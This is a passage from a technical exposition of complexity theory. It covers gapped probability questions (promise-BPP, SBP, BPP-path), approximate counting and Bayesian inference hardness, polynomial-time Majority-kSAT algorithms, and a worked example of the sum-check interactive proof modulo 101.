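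*On the Quantum Black-Box Complexity of Majority* shows that a classical method that is never wrong but may give up half of the time needs exactly N queries. In an election decided by one vote, an official who has counted all but one of the ballots can be certain of the winner only if the remaining ballot is for the loser. Slightly fewer than half of the ballots are for the loser, so an official who stops one ballot early has to give up more than half of the time.

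With N = 2^m, these results rule out an efficient method that only runs the program and looks at the answers, but not one that reads the program's code, as the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do.

### The complete problem for promise-BPP

The gapped circuit question asks whether a circuit accepts at least 2/3 or at most 1/3 of its inputs, given the promise that one of these holds. It belongs to promise-BPP because sampling answers it, and it is complete for the class almost by definition. For any problem in promise-BPP and any input x that keeps the promise, the construction from computations to circuits turns the randomised algorithm's run on x into a circuit whose inputs are the coin flips. That circuit accepts at least 2/3 of its inputs if the right answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no, as the gapped circuit question requires.

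The same construction does not give a complete problem for BPP, because some circuits break the promise. Many papers avoid this difficulty by using "BPP" to mean the promise version. *The Guided Local Hamiltonian Problem for Stoquastic Hamiltonians* (2025), which concerns quantum systems, does so explicitly in order to refer to complete problems.

The width of the gap makes little difference. Because repetition can widen the gap, the question remains complete even when the circuit is promised to accept either more than 99.99% of its inputs or fewer than 0.01%. The problem clearly becomes easier only when the circuit must accept all of its inputs or none, because evaluating it on any one input then settles the question without randomness.

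*New ways of studying the BPP = P conjecture* (Chen and Tell, 2023) surveys attempts to remove randomness from efficient algorithms in general. An efficient deterministic algorithm for the gapped circuit question would prove that BPP equals P. The converse may fail, because relative to some oracles every BPP problem has an efficient deterministic algorithm but approximating a circuit's acceptance probability does not.

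### Tiny probabilities

Suppose that a formula with 100 variables has either at most 2^39 satisfying assignments or at least 2^40, and we want to know which. The two cases differ by at least a factor of two, but random sampling is still impractical. The probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula is either at most 2^-61 or at least 2^-60, and even at 2^-60 a sampler would need around 10^18 tries to see one satisfying assignment.

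A gap of this kind can hide an NP-complete problem. Take any formula φ and add one artificial solution, using a selector variable z:

(z and φ) or (not z and every other variable is false)

If φ has N satisfying assignments, this formula has N + 1. Its count is 1 if φ is unsatisfiable and at least 2 if φ is satisfiable, so distinguishing these cases is already as hard as satisfiability.

An oracle for NP problems is also enough to answer such questions. In the early 1980s, Larry Stockmeyer built on Michael Sipser's hashing technique to show how to approximate counts at a low level of the polynomial hierarchy. A common version uses the random parity conditions from Toda's theorem, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions. Here a coin flip decides whether a condition requires an odd or an even number of true variables. In the running example, requiring an odd number of true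 variables among x1 and x3 leaves two of the four satisfying assignments, and also requiring x2 to be true leaves one.

With j conditions, we expect N/2^j solutions to survive. If N is at most 2^j/8, the chance that any survive is at most 1/8. If N is at least 8 × 2^j, the chance that none survive is also at most 1/8, because whether one solution survives is almost independent of whether any other does. For each j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the algorithm uses the NP oracle to check whether any solution survives, repeats this with fresh conditions, and takes the majority answer. If j is the largest value for which the majority answer is yes, N probably lies between 2^j/8 and 16 × 2^j.

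That estimate is too crude to separate 2^39 from 2^40, but we can sharpen it by taking the conjunction of c copies of φ, each with its own variables. The new formula has N^c satisfying assignments, so an estimate of N^c within a factor of 16 gives an estimate of N within a factor of 16^(1/c). Forty copies reduce the error to about 7%. Practical programs called approximate model counters work in a similar way, with a SAT solver in place of the oracle.

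If the usual beliefs are right, approximate counting is therefore much easier than exact counting. A randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can count approximately, whereas exact counts would be enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. But the oracle gives no real advantage near a threshold of 1/2. Using polynomially many copies reduces the relative error to one over a polynomial, and sampling achieves about the same precision without the oracle when the probability is near 1/2.

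### Proving that a set is large

A prover can take the place of the oracle. Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser published the set lower bound protocol in 1986, as part of a proof that verifiers that keep their coin flips secret gain little over those that reveal them. Let S be a set whose members the verifier can recognise, such as the satisfying assignments of φ, and suppose again that S has either at least 2^40 members or at most 2^39. The verifier sends the prover 41 random parity conditions, and the prover must reply with a member of S that satisfies all of them.

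A given member satisfies all 41 conditions with probability 2^-41. If S has at most 2^39 members, the chance that any of them does is at most 2^39/2^41, or 1/4. If S has 2^40 members, their chances add up to 1/2, but this sum counts some outcomes more than once. For each pair of members, we subtract the chance that both satisfy the conditions. These chances total at most 1/8, which leaves at least 3/8. If S is larger, the prover's chance of having a member that satisfies the conditions is at least as high.

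This leaves a gapped question with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/8. The verifier repeats the exchange 590 times, a number given by the sampling formula with a margin of 1/16, and accepts if the prover succeeds in more than 5/16 of the rounds. The verdict is wrong at most 1% of the time. All the rounds can take place at once, with a single message from each side. Seeing all the conditions together doesn't help a dishonest prover, because only the verifier's coins determine whether a suitable member exists in each round.

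A prover can use the protocol to show that a formula has many satisfying assignments, but not that it has few. If the prover fails to produce a member of S, S may be small, or the prover may not have tried.

Even an honest prover fails in many of these rounds. Böhler, Glaßer and Meister (2002), in *Error-bounded probabilistic computations between MA and AM*, use a variant in which an honest prover always succeeds. The verifier picks k random functions, each mapping members of S to k-bit strings. The prover must find a member of S that collides under every function, meaning that for each function some other member maps to the same string. One function can give at most 2^k members a value that no other member shares, so if S has more than k × 2^k members, at least one collides under all k functions. If S has at most 2^(k-1) members, a given member collides under one function with probability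 at most 1/2 and under all k with probability at most 2^-k, so the chance that any member does is at most 1/2. This variant needs a gap larger than a factor of two, which joining copies of the formula provides.

### Three ways to put a gap into PP

Böhler and colleagues gave the name SBP, for "small bounded-error probability", to the class of problems with a gap around a tiny threshold. A problem is in SBP if some polynomial-time program accepts with probability above (1 + ε)2^-p when the answer is yes and below (1 - ε)2^-p when it is no, where ε is a positive constant and p is a polynomial in the length of the input. If p were constant, this would define BPP.

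The class SBP also arises from adding a gap to one of three equivalent definitions of PP. A yes answer can mean that a program has more accepting than rejecting sequences of coin flips, that a #P count exceeds a number computable in polynomial time, or that one #P count exceeds another. If we require the two numbers to differ by a constant factor, the definitions give three classes that appear to be different. The first definition gives BPP, the second gives SBP, and the third gives a class called BPP-path.

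The equivalence fails because the constructions that connect the definitions add a large known number to both sides. When we turn "does φ have two solutions rather than one?" into a majority question, the selector and its block add almost 2^n assignments to the count. The two possible counts still differ by one, which is all that PP requires, but their ratio falls from two to nearly one.

SBP lies between MA and AM, two classes that László Babai introduced in 1985 and named after a verifier, Arthur, and a prover, Merlin. In MA, Merlin sends a proof and Arthur checks it with a randomised algorithm. In AM, Arthur first sends random coin flips and Merlin then replies. The set lower bound protocol has this form, so AM contains SBP.

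SBP contains MA because a program can guess Merlin's proof at random and run Arthur's check on it. Suppose the proof has q bits and Arthur's check is repeated enough times to make its chance of error much smaller than 2^-q. If a valid proof exists, the program picks it with probability at least 2^-q and then almost always accepts. If there is none, the program accepts with probability far below 2^-q. Since MA contains NP, SBP does too.

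Böhler and colleagues also constructed an oracle relative to which SBP is not closed under complement, so the set lower bound protocol is probably one-sided because of the problem itself. Like BPP, SBP has no known complete problem, though its promise version does. *Small Bounded-Error Computations and Completeness* (2003), by the same three researchers, gives an oracle relative to which SBP has no complete problem.

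### Conditional probabilities

Conditional probabilities show most clearly that even a wide gap can leave a question hard. Given a formula φ with n variables, pick an assignment x at random and flip two more coins, z and w. Let E be the event that

(z = 1 and x satisfies φ) or (z = 0, x is all false, and w = 0)

If N assignments satisfy φ, E contains 2N outcomes with z = 1, since w can take either value, and one outcome with z = 0. The probability that z = 1 given E is therefore 2N/(2N + 1). This is 0 if φ is unsatisfiable and at least 2/3 otherwise. For the running example it is 8/9.

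So the gap is at least 2/3, but answering the question still decides satisfiability. More coins can widen the gap. If z = 0 counts only when ten extra coins all show 0, the conditional probability is either 0 or at least 1024/1025. This is why estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* states this result for Bayesian networks.

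Sampling works well when the condition E is reasonably likely. The algorithm runs the experiment repeatedly, discards the runs in which E does not happen, and computes how often z = 1 in the rest. A few dozen usable runs would be enough. In the running example E has probability 9/32, so about two runs in seven are usable. But if φ has 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, E has probability 3/2^102, and each usable run takes about 1.7 × 10^30 attempts.

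Conditioning does not make the exact question harder. The conditional probability of z = 1 given E is above 1/2 exactly when E contains more outcomes with z = 1 than with z = 0. Checking this means comparing two #P counts, which is a PP question. With a constant gap, the same comparison defines BPP-path.

The name comes from another way of describing the class, which counts all paths of a coin-flipping computation equally, even if some are longer than others. Suppose a program guesses an assignment to φ and rejects at once if the assignment doesn't satisfy φ. Otherwise, it flips n + 1 more coins and accepts whatever they show. The acceptance probability is still N/2^n. But each satisfying assignment accounts for 2^(n+1) paths and each of the others for only one, so if φ is satisfiable, more than two thirds of the paths accept. Counting paths equally amounts to conditioning on a rare event,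 since it ignores how unlikely the long paths are.

Han et al. (1997), in *Threshold Computation and Cryptographic Security*, compared the two ways of counting. Simon had proved in 1975 that both give the same class, PP, when there is no gap. With a gap, they give BPP and BPP-path. Han et al. proved that BPP-path contains NP, and even every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with logarithmically many queries to an NP oracle. If BPP-path equalled BPP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

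They also proved that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can solve every problem in BPP-path. This is easy to see with approximate counting, since the algorithm can estimate the numbers of accepting and rejecting paths to within a small factor and compare them. The gap still helps a good deal, because if the same method worked for all of PP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by Toda's theorem.

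### Approximate Bayesian inference

People usually use a Bayesian network to find a conditional probability, such as the probability of a disease given some symptoms. Without any observations, sampling along the arrows estimates the probability of any quantity to within 0.1 with 265 samples, whatever the tables contain. Observations make approximation hard. A network of coin flips and gates can easily express the event E with a single observed quantity, the output.

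Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this holds whether the error is a fixed amount or a fixed factor. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm would also imply that NP lies within RP, the class of problems with a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that can err only when the answer is yes. Huggins adds that Dan Roth later proved approximation within a factor to be #P-complete. A conditional probability is a ratio of two counts, and a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can approximate both, so the #P-completeness claim can't be right unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, and we should expect NP-hardness at most.

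Four years later, in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) found that approximation is easy in a large class of networks, those without extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to 0. Their algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting, which does not throw any samples away. It samples the unobserved quantities along the arrows, holds the observed ones at their observed values, and weights each sample by the probability the tables give those observations. If the observed quantity is the output of a gate, nearly all the weights may be zero. If it is a symptom that occurs in 20% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it, no weight is more than ten times another, so every sample contributes. They also give a deterministic version, which takes time 2^((log n)^d), where d grows with the depth of the network.

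Huggins concludes from this that determinism makes inference hard, and that inference is tractable as long as the quantities are really random. That is true only when the number of observed quantities stays below a constant, a condition that *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) includes.

Many weak observations together can have almost the same effect as one exact observation. Suppose the event E is a list of clauses with 200 variables in total, and each clause has 70 noisy tests. Each test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the clause holds and 0.1 if it fails. If every test comes out positive, an assignment that breaks even one clause is at least 9^70 times less likely than one that satisfies them all. That factor is about 6 × 10^66, while there are only about 1.6 × 10^60 assignments. Conditioning on the tests is therefore almost the same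 as conditioning on E, even though every probability in the tables is between 0.1 and 0.9.

Moderate tables do not help with every question either. Suppose we ask whether some setting of a chosen group of quantities has probability above a threshold, with the other quantities left to chance. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* proves that this exact question remains complete for NP with a PP oracle even when there are no observations and every table entry is close to 1/2.

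### From the kind of gap to the class

| Question | Guarantee | Class | Known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a probability above 1/2? | None, or an exponentially small margin | PP | Exact counting, in exponential time |
| Is a probability above 1/2? | Margin of at least one over a polynomial | Promise-BPP | Sampling |
| Is a probability above a known, tiny threshold? | The two cases differ by a constant factor | Promise version of SBP; NP-hard | Approximate counting with an NP oracle; a prover can also establish a yes answer |
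| Is a conditional probability above 1/2? | None | PP | Exact counting, in exponential time |
| Is a conditional probability above 1/2? | Constant margin, but the condition may be very unlikely | Promise version of BPP-path; NP-hard | Approximate counting with an NP oracle |
| Is a conditional probability in a Bayesian network above 1/2? | Constant margin, few observations, no extreme table entries | Promise-BPP | Likelihood weighting |

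## Exact thresholds that are easy to decide

A gapped question normally requires a promise that the probability stays away from the threshold. For some kinds of input, this promise is unnecessary because the probability can't fall just short of the threshold. The best-known case is Majority-kSAT, which asks whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. The formula is written as a list of short clauses, each with at most k terms, where a term is a variable or its negation.

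*MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) proves that an algorithm can decide Majority-kSAT in linear time for every fixed k. The best earlier algorithm took exponential time. Many researchers had assumed that Majority-3SAT was PP-complete, since 3-SAT is as hard as satisfiability for general formulas. The paper cites 18 works that either asserted that Majority-3SAT was intractable or noted that its status was open.

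This doesn't contradict the PP-completeness of the general question. The proof of that result moved the threshold back to 1/2 with one long clause, which fails on only a tiny fraction of assignments. Short clauses can't replace it, because a clause with k terms fails on at least a 2^-k fraction of all assignments, and so does any nonempty list of such clauses.

### Disjoint clauses and sunflowers

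The method is simplest for clauses with two terms. Such a clause holds with probability 3/4. Clauses with no variables in common are independent, so three of them all hold with probability 27/64, which is less than half. The algorithm greedily picks clauses that share no variables and answers no if it finds three. If it finds only one or two, every other clause shares a variable with a picked clause. It then tries each of the at most nine ways to satisfy the picked clauses. Each remaining clause then has at most one term left, and counting the satisfying assignments of one-term clauses is trivial.

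In the running example, (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3), the clauses share x2, so the algorithm picks only one, say (x1 or x2). There are three ways to satisfy this clause. If x1 and x2 are both true, x3 must be true, which gives one satisfying assignment. If only x1 is true, x3 is free, which gives two. If only x2 is true, x3 must be true, which gives one more. Four of the eight assignments therefore satisfy the formula, so the answer is yes.

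With three-term clauses, the same procedure leaves two-term clauses, and counting their satisfying assignments is already #P-complete. Akmal and Williams get around this with sunflowers, which are sets of clauses that share certain terms, the core, and have no other variables in common. Consider

(a or b1 or c1) and (a or b2 or c2) and ... and (a or b8 or c8) and (u or v or w)

The first eight clauses form a sunflower with core a. If a is true, they all hold. If a is false, eight disjoint two-term clauses remain, and they all hold with probability (3/4)^8, or about 0.10. The eight clauses therefore all hold with probability about 0.55, but adding the last clause brings the probability below half. The last clause fails for at least an eighth of the assignments with a true, so those assignments contribute at most 7/16 to the total. Those with a false contribute at most 0.05. The total is therefore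 at most 0.488 for any u, v and w, as long as none of them is a.

The algorithm for three-term clauses looks for this pattern. If some term appears in every clause, the answer is yes, because making that term true satisfies the formula. Otherwise, the algorithm picks disjoint three-term clauses and answers no if it finds six, since at most (7/8)^6, or about 0.45, of all assignments satisfy all six. If it finds five or fewer, it tries each of the at most 7^5 = 16,807 ways of satisfying them and looks for disjoint two-term clauses in what remains.

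Suppose it finds 242 of these. At most two can be original clauses of the formula, because three would make the answer no. So at least 240 of them came from three-term clauses that each lost a term. The picked clauses have at most 15 variables, so only 30 different terms could have been lost. At least eight clauses must therefore have lost the same term, so they form a sunflower like the one above. Some other clause lacks that term, so the answer is no. If the algorithm finds fewer than 242, it tries every way of satisfying those too and counts the rest exactly.

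The algorithm often answers without computing the number of satisfying assignments. When one literal appears in every clause, computing that number would require counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula with two literals per clause, which is #P-complete.

For larger k, the cores can have up to k - 2 terms, and the algorithm has to search for several kinds of sunflowers. The algorithm also works for any fixed rational threshold, so it can find any fixed number of the first binary digits of a count. But finding the whole count by binary search requires thresholds with more and more digits, and the algorithm does not stay efficient for those.

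### At least half and more than half

For formulas in general, counting a tie as a yes or a no doesn't affect how hard the question is, because adding a suitable block to the formula can shift the count by one. This block needs long clauses, and without them the two versions differ sharply in difficulty.

Suppose φ is a formula with n variables, N satisfying assignments and at most three terms in each clause. Adding a new variable z to every clause gives a formula equivalent to "z or φ", with at most four terms in each clause. A uniformly random assignment satisfies this new formula with probability 1/2 + N/2^(n+1). Since this is never below 1/2, asking whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the new formula is trivial. But the probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when φ is satisfiable, so asking whether more than half of the assignments satisfy a formula is NP-hard when clauses can have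 up to k terms, for any k ≥ 4.

For k = 3, this construction encodes only satisfiability for two-term clauses, which has a fast algorithm. Akmal and Williams show that the strict question, "more than half?", can be decided in polynomial time when k is 3 or less.

They also show that for larger k the strict question is in NP, so it is NP-complete and, if the usual beliefs are right, easier than PP. The algorithm first checks that at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula. It either finds that the fraction is above half or accounts for satisfying assignments that make up exactly half of the total, in which case one further satisfying assignment is enough to prove a yes answer.

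### The empty interval below a threshold

Tantau (2022), in *On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas*, explains this difference by asking which probabilities are possible at all. With one-term clauses, the only possible values are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, together with 0. With at most two terms per clause, the largest values are

1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 17/32, 33/64, ...

These values all have the form 1/2 + 2^-e, and they get arbitrarily close to 1/2. After 1/2, the next value down is 15/32, the probability of (a or b) and (c or d) and (c or e). No formula with two-term clauses has a probability strictly between 15/32 and 1/2, however many variables it has.

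The question "at least half?" is therefore gapped for these formulas, and sampling can answer it. If we move the threshold to 31/64, the middle of the empty interval, the margin is always at least 1/64. By the sampling formula, 9,432 random assignments are then enough to keep the chance of error to at most 1%, even if the formula has a million variables. Sampling can't answer "more than half?" in this way, because the probability may be exactly 1/2 or only slightly above it.

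Tantau proved that the same holds for every clause length k and every threshold. No possible value lies in some interval just below the threshold, but the possible values may get arbitrarily close to it from above. With three-term clauses, for example, they get arbitrarily close to 3/4, because the formula (a or b or x1) and ... and (a or b or xi) has probability 3/4 + 2^-(i+2).

The proof shows that the possible probabilities for a given k contain no infinite increasing sequence. Values below the threshold therefore can't come arbitrarily close to it, because we could then pick such a sequence from them. The probabilities in such a sequence would stay above some positive number, which would limit how many disjoint clauses each formula could have, since each one multiplies the probability by at most 1 - 2^-k. Trying all the settings of the variables in a largest possible set of disjoint clauses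 splits each formula into a limited number of cases with shorter clauses, and the formula's probability is the sum over these cases. If the values for shorter clauses contain no infinite increasing sequence, neither do sums of a fixed number of them. The induction starts from one-term clauses, whose values 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... contain no such sequence.

The empty interval also gives a much simpler algorithm. Suppose a two-term formula contains the sunflower (a or x1) and ... and (a or x6). We can replace these six clauses with the single clause "a". This loses only satisfying assignments in which a is false and all six x's are true, so the probability falls by at most 1/128. That is too little to cross an interval of width 1/32, so a probability of at least half stays at least half. The algorithm collapses large sunflowers in this way until none remain, and no step moves the probability across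 the interval. A 1960 theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado guarantees that a formula without large sunflowers has a limited number of clauses, so the algorithm can then try every assignment.

Collapsing can change the answer to the strict question. For example, the six clauses alone have probability 1/2 + 1/128, while the clause "a" has probability exactly 1/2. If the collapsed formula's probability equals the threshold, we still need to know whether the original formula has any satisfying assignments that the collapsed one doesn't, and this can be as hard as satisfiability.

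Raising the threshold can make the question easier or harder. With four-term clauses, deciding whether the probability is more than 15/32 is NP-complete, deciding whether it is more than 63/128 takes polynomial time, and deciding whether it is more than 1/2 is NP-complete again. Tantau traces this to whether a formula whose probability equals the threshold can have a one-term clause, which leaves room for three more terms. The formula "a and (b or c or d or e)" has such a clause and has probability 15/32. Given any three-term formula φ, we can replace the clause "a" with "a or C" for each clause C of φ. This raises the probability above 15/32 exactly when φ is satisfiable. No formula with a one-term clause has probability 63/128, because its other clauses would have to hold with probability 63/64, and even one four-term clause limits that probability to at most 15/16.

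### Where the method stops working

A fixed limit on length has to apply to every clause. If a single clause may have any length, deciding whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula is NP-hard when the other clauses have up to three terms and PP-complete when they have up to four. The formulas in the proof that MAJSAT is PP-complete already have this form. We can't get around the problem by making each term of the long clause true in turn and running the fast algorithm on what remains, because the algorithm only decides whether each resulting probability reaches a threshold, and we can't add up such answers to get a total.

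The threshold also has to be a fixed fraction of all assignments. Delbert Bailey, Víctor Dalmau and Phokion Kolaitis showed in 2001 that it is PP-complete to decide whether a formula with three-term clauses has more than 2^(n/3) satisfying assignments. As a fraction of all assignments, that threshold shrinks exponentially as n grows, and the empty interval below it shrinks too.

Questions about conditional probabilities can be NP-hard even at a threshold of 1/2. Akmal and Williams show this for the question of whether x1 is true in at least half of the satisfying assignments of a formula G with three-term clauses. They argue that if we could decide this for any such formula, we could set x1 to its more common value, do the same for x2, and continue until every variable had a value. If G is satisfiable, each step keeps at least half of the remaining satisfying assignments, so the result satisfies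 G.

Short clauses make some nested questions easier. One is whether some setting of a chosen group of variables lets at least half of the settings of the other variables satisfy the formula. This is complete for NP with a PP oracle in general, but Akmal and Williams show that it is only NP-complete when clauses have three terms. They also conjectured that, for any fixed clause length, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether at least half of the chosen group's settings do this, rather than at least one. Tantau proved the conjecture.

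None of this has yet produced a practical method for k = 3. Akmal and Williams's algorithm for a threshold of 1/2 runs in linear time, but the constant factor in their analysis is more than 10^118. They say they were "extremely loose" and that a smaller constant is certainly possible. For lower thresholds, their bound is a tower of exponentials that gets taller as the threshold falls.

Tantau's general bound on the width of the empty interval is similarly weak. For two-term clauses and a threshold of 1/2, it gives about 2^-22,500, while the true width is 1/32. For three-term clauses, the width below 1/2 is at most 1/128, because (a or b) and (c or d) and (e or f or g) has probability 63/128, but Tantau leaves the exact value open. Without a good estimate of the width, we don't know how many samples would be enough.

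Tantau also describes an algorithm that doesn't need to know the width. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability, repeatedly splits the case that contributes most to the difference between them, and stops when both bounds are on the same side of the threshold. Tantau sketches a proof that the number of splits depends only on the clause length and the threshold, but reports no experiments and says they are needed to find out how fast the algorithm is in practice.

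## How an interactive proof verifies an exact count

Exact threshold questions are hard again when clauses can be any length. An interactive proof can still settle them, because a powerful prover can convince the verifier of the exact count.

In the earlier counting debate, Alice had to split her false count into two halves, and Bob knew which half to challenge. Without Bob, the verifier could pick a half at random. But Alice can put the whole error into one half, so in each round the verifier has only a 1/2 chance of picking the half that contains it. The chance of catching her may be as low as 1/8 with three variables and 2^-100 with a hundred.

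In the sum-check protocol, the verifier chooses from a huge number of alternatives instead of two, and a lie shows up in nearly all of them. The protocol goes back to work from 1989, which Lund, Fortnow and colleagues published in 1992 as *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. Their protocol verifies permanents. They credit the version for formulas, described here, to László Babai and Lance Fortnow and to Adi Shamir.

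### Turning the formula into a polynomial

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not a" becomes 1 - a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b - ab. Replacing each gate in this way is called arithmetisation. The running example, (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3), becomes

g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 - x1x2)(1 - x2 + x2x3)

This polynomial equals 1 on the four satisfying assignments and 0 on the other four, so its sum over all eight assignments is the count. We can also evaluate it at points that are not assignments. For example, g(10, 3, 2) = (-17)(4) = -68. The protocol depends on such values, even though they have no logical meaning.

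To keep the numbers short, both parties calculate modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The remainders form a finite field, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) all work. The prime has to be larger than any possible count, because otherwise a claim wrong by exactly p would look true. For three variables, 101 is more than large enough, and -68 becomes 33. For a hundred variables, p needs 31 digits. In Lund and colleagues' protocol, the prover finds p and sends a short proof that it is prime.

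The verifier evaluates g at a single point, gate by gate, without multiplying it out. This takes time proportional to the size S of the formula, and the degree of g is at most S, as Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* explains. A circuit that reuses values can produce a polynomial of far higher degree, since squaring a variable m times in a row gives degree 2^m. We can avoid this by first translating the circuit into a formula with gate variables, using the count-preserving reduction from the proof that MAJSAT is PP-complete.

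### The running example modulo 101

The prover claims that the sum is 4. It then sends a summary, which is the sum of g over all values of x2 and x3, written as a polynomial in X, where X stands for x1. If x2 is 0, each value of x3 contributes X. If x2 is 1, x3 = 0 contributes 0 and x3 = 1 contributes 1. The true summary is therefore 2X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which are the numbers of satisfying assignments with x1 false and with x1 true. The verifier checks that these values add up to 4.

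Next, the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and substitutes it for X. The summary gives 21, so the prover is committed to the claim that g(10, x2, x3) sums to 21 over the four settings of x2 and x3. This claim has the same form as the first but one fewer variable.

The second true summary leaves x2 open and sums over x3. It is (10 - 9X)(2 - X), or 20 - 28X + 9X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 1, which add up to the claimed 21. If the next random number is 3, the new claim is 17. The last summary is 34 - 51X, with values 34 and -17, which add up to 17. If the last random number is 2, the claim becomes -68, or 33 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(10, 3, 2) itself, also gets 33, and accepts.

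Now suppose the prover claims 5. The true summary would fail the first check, so the prover must send something else, such as 3X + 1, whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. This agrees with the true summary, 2X + 1, only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, both polynomials give 1, and the prover can tell the truth from then on. If the verifier picks 10, the true value is 21 but the prover is committed to 31, so it has to lie again.

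| Round | True summary | Dishonest summary | Random point | True value | Dishonest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 1 | 3X + 1 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 2 | 20 - 28X + 9X² | 30 - 43X + 14X² | 3 | 17 | 27 |
| 3 | 34 - 51X | 34 - 41X | 2 | 33 | 53 |

Every dishonest summary passes its check. In the second round, for example, 30 and 1 add up to 31. But at the end the prover is committed to 53 and the verifier calculates 33, so it rejects.

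### The chance that a lie survives

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. This also holds modulo a prime. The three summaries in the example have degrees 1, 2 and 1, so the chance that a false summary matches the true one at one of the random points is at most (1 + 2 + 1)/101 = 4/101. This bound is nearly the best possible, because a prover that arranges as many agreements as it can in every round escapes detection about 3.9% of the time. The false second summary in the table, for example, agrees with the true one at X = 1 and X = 2.

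Published bounds are usually a little looser because they treat all rounds alike. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), for instance, multiplies the number of variables by the total degree of the polynomial, which would give 12/101 here. It also points out that the proof requires the verifier to check the degree of each summary. Without that check, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that differs from 2X + 1 only at X = 0, where its value is 2 instead of 1. The values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5, and the lie would go undetected whenever the verifier's random value was not 0, which has probability 100/101.

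A larger prime makes the error negligible. For a formula of size 1,000 with a hundred variables and a prime just above 2^100, the error is less than 10^-25. The exchange takes a hundred rounds, and in each round the prover sends at most 1,001 numbers of 31 digits.

A small error in the claimed count is no harder to catch than a large one. Whether the prover falsely claims 5 or 80, it must send a wrong summary, which differs from the true one at almost every point. The verifier therefore always accepts the correct count from an honest prover and almost never accepts a wrong count, even one that is off by a single assignment out of 2^100.

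### From a verified count to PP and PSPACE

Once the verifier has checked a count, it can compare the count with any threshold. For a problem in PP, the count-preserving reduction gives the verifier a formula whose number of satisfying assignments, N, equals the number of accepting coin-flip sequences. The prover states N and proves it by sum-check, and the verifier compares N with 2^(m-1), where m is the number of coin flips. The prover can therefore prove a "no" answer as well as a "yes" answer, even when N is exactly 2^(m-1), whereas the set lower bound protocol could only show that a set was large.

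Every problem in PP therefore has an interactive proof. So does every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a #P oracle, since the verifier can run that algorithm itself and ask the prover to prove each oracle answer. By Toda's theorem, this includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. Lund and colleagues proved this using the permanent, which is #P-complete. Expanding a permanent along its first row turns a claim about its value into several claims about the permanents of smaller matrices. To merge two of these claims, about matrices C and D, the verifier asks the prover for the permanent of C + x(D - C) as a polynomial in x, checks that its values at 0 and 1 match the two claims, and substitutes a random x to get a single new claim.

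This was a surprise at the time. Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Michael Sipser had conjectured a few years earlier that some problems whose complements are in NP have no interactive proofs. They had also constructed an oracle relative to which this is true.

Verifying an exact count also seems to take many rounds. The set lower bound protocol needs one message from each side, but if a protocol could verify permanents in a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

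Shamir (1992) showed in *IP = PSPACE* that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with polynomial memory. It is easy to show that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. An algorithm can compute the best possible prover's chance of success in polynomial memory by going through the tree of possible conversations one branch at a time, averaging over the verifier's coin flips and taking the maximum over the prover's replies. Katz (2011) notes in *Notes on Complexity Theory* that an optimal prover therefore never needs more than polynomial memory.

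For the other half, the formula begins with a string of "for all" and "there is" quantifiers instead of a single count. "For all x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes their arithmetic "or". Each of these steps can double the degree in the remaining variables, so the degree may reach 2^n and the summaries become too long to send. Shamir kept the degree low with dummy variables. Alexander Shen's later, simpler method replaces a polynomial p(x) with (1 - x)p(0) + xp(1) whenever its degree gets too high. The new polynomial has degree 1 and agrees with p at 0 and 1.

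Irving and colleagues found that debates between two provers with unlimited computation can also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. So in principle, a judge who can flip coins and calculate in a finite field can decide the same problems with only one prover.

### What the honest prover has to compute

To send the first summary, the prover must sum g over all 2^(n-1) assignments to the other variables, for enough values of X to determine the polynomial. The number of assignments halves in each later round. Georgetown University estimates that the prover takes about S² × 2^n steps in total for a formula of size S with n variables, or about 10^36 steps when S is 1,000 and n is 100. The verifier takes about S steps per round.

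The honest prover has to state the count, so it cannot do much better than this without a faster way to count. The algorithms of October 2026 are faster in theory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes Anthropic's method as a way to sum products of arbitrary tables of numbers. The prover's sums have this form, with one table for each clause, so the method should speed up the prover too. But even with Majdoddin's improvements, and in the favourable case of as many clauses as variables, the method's proved bound beats the best earlier counting methods only beyond about 2^420 clauses. OpenAI's version is further from practical use. Dias and Lima (2026) calculate in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, its proved running time beats trying every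 assignment only when the number of variables and clauses exceeds about 2^1,000,000,000.

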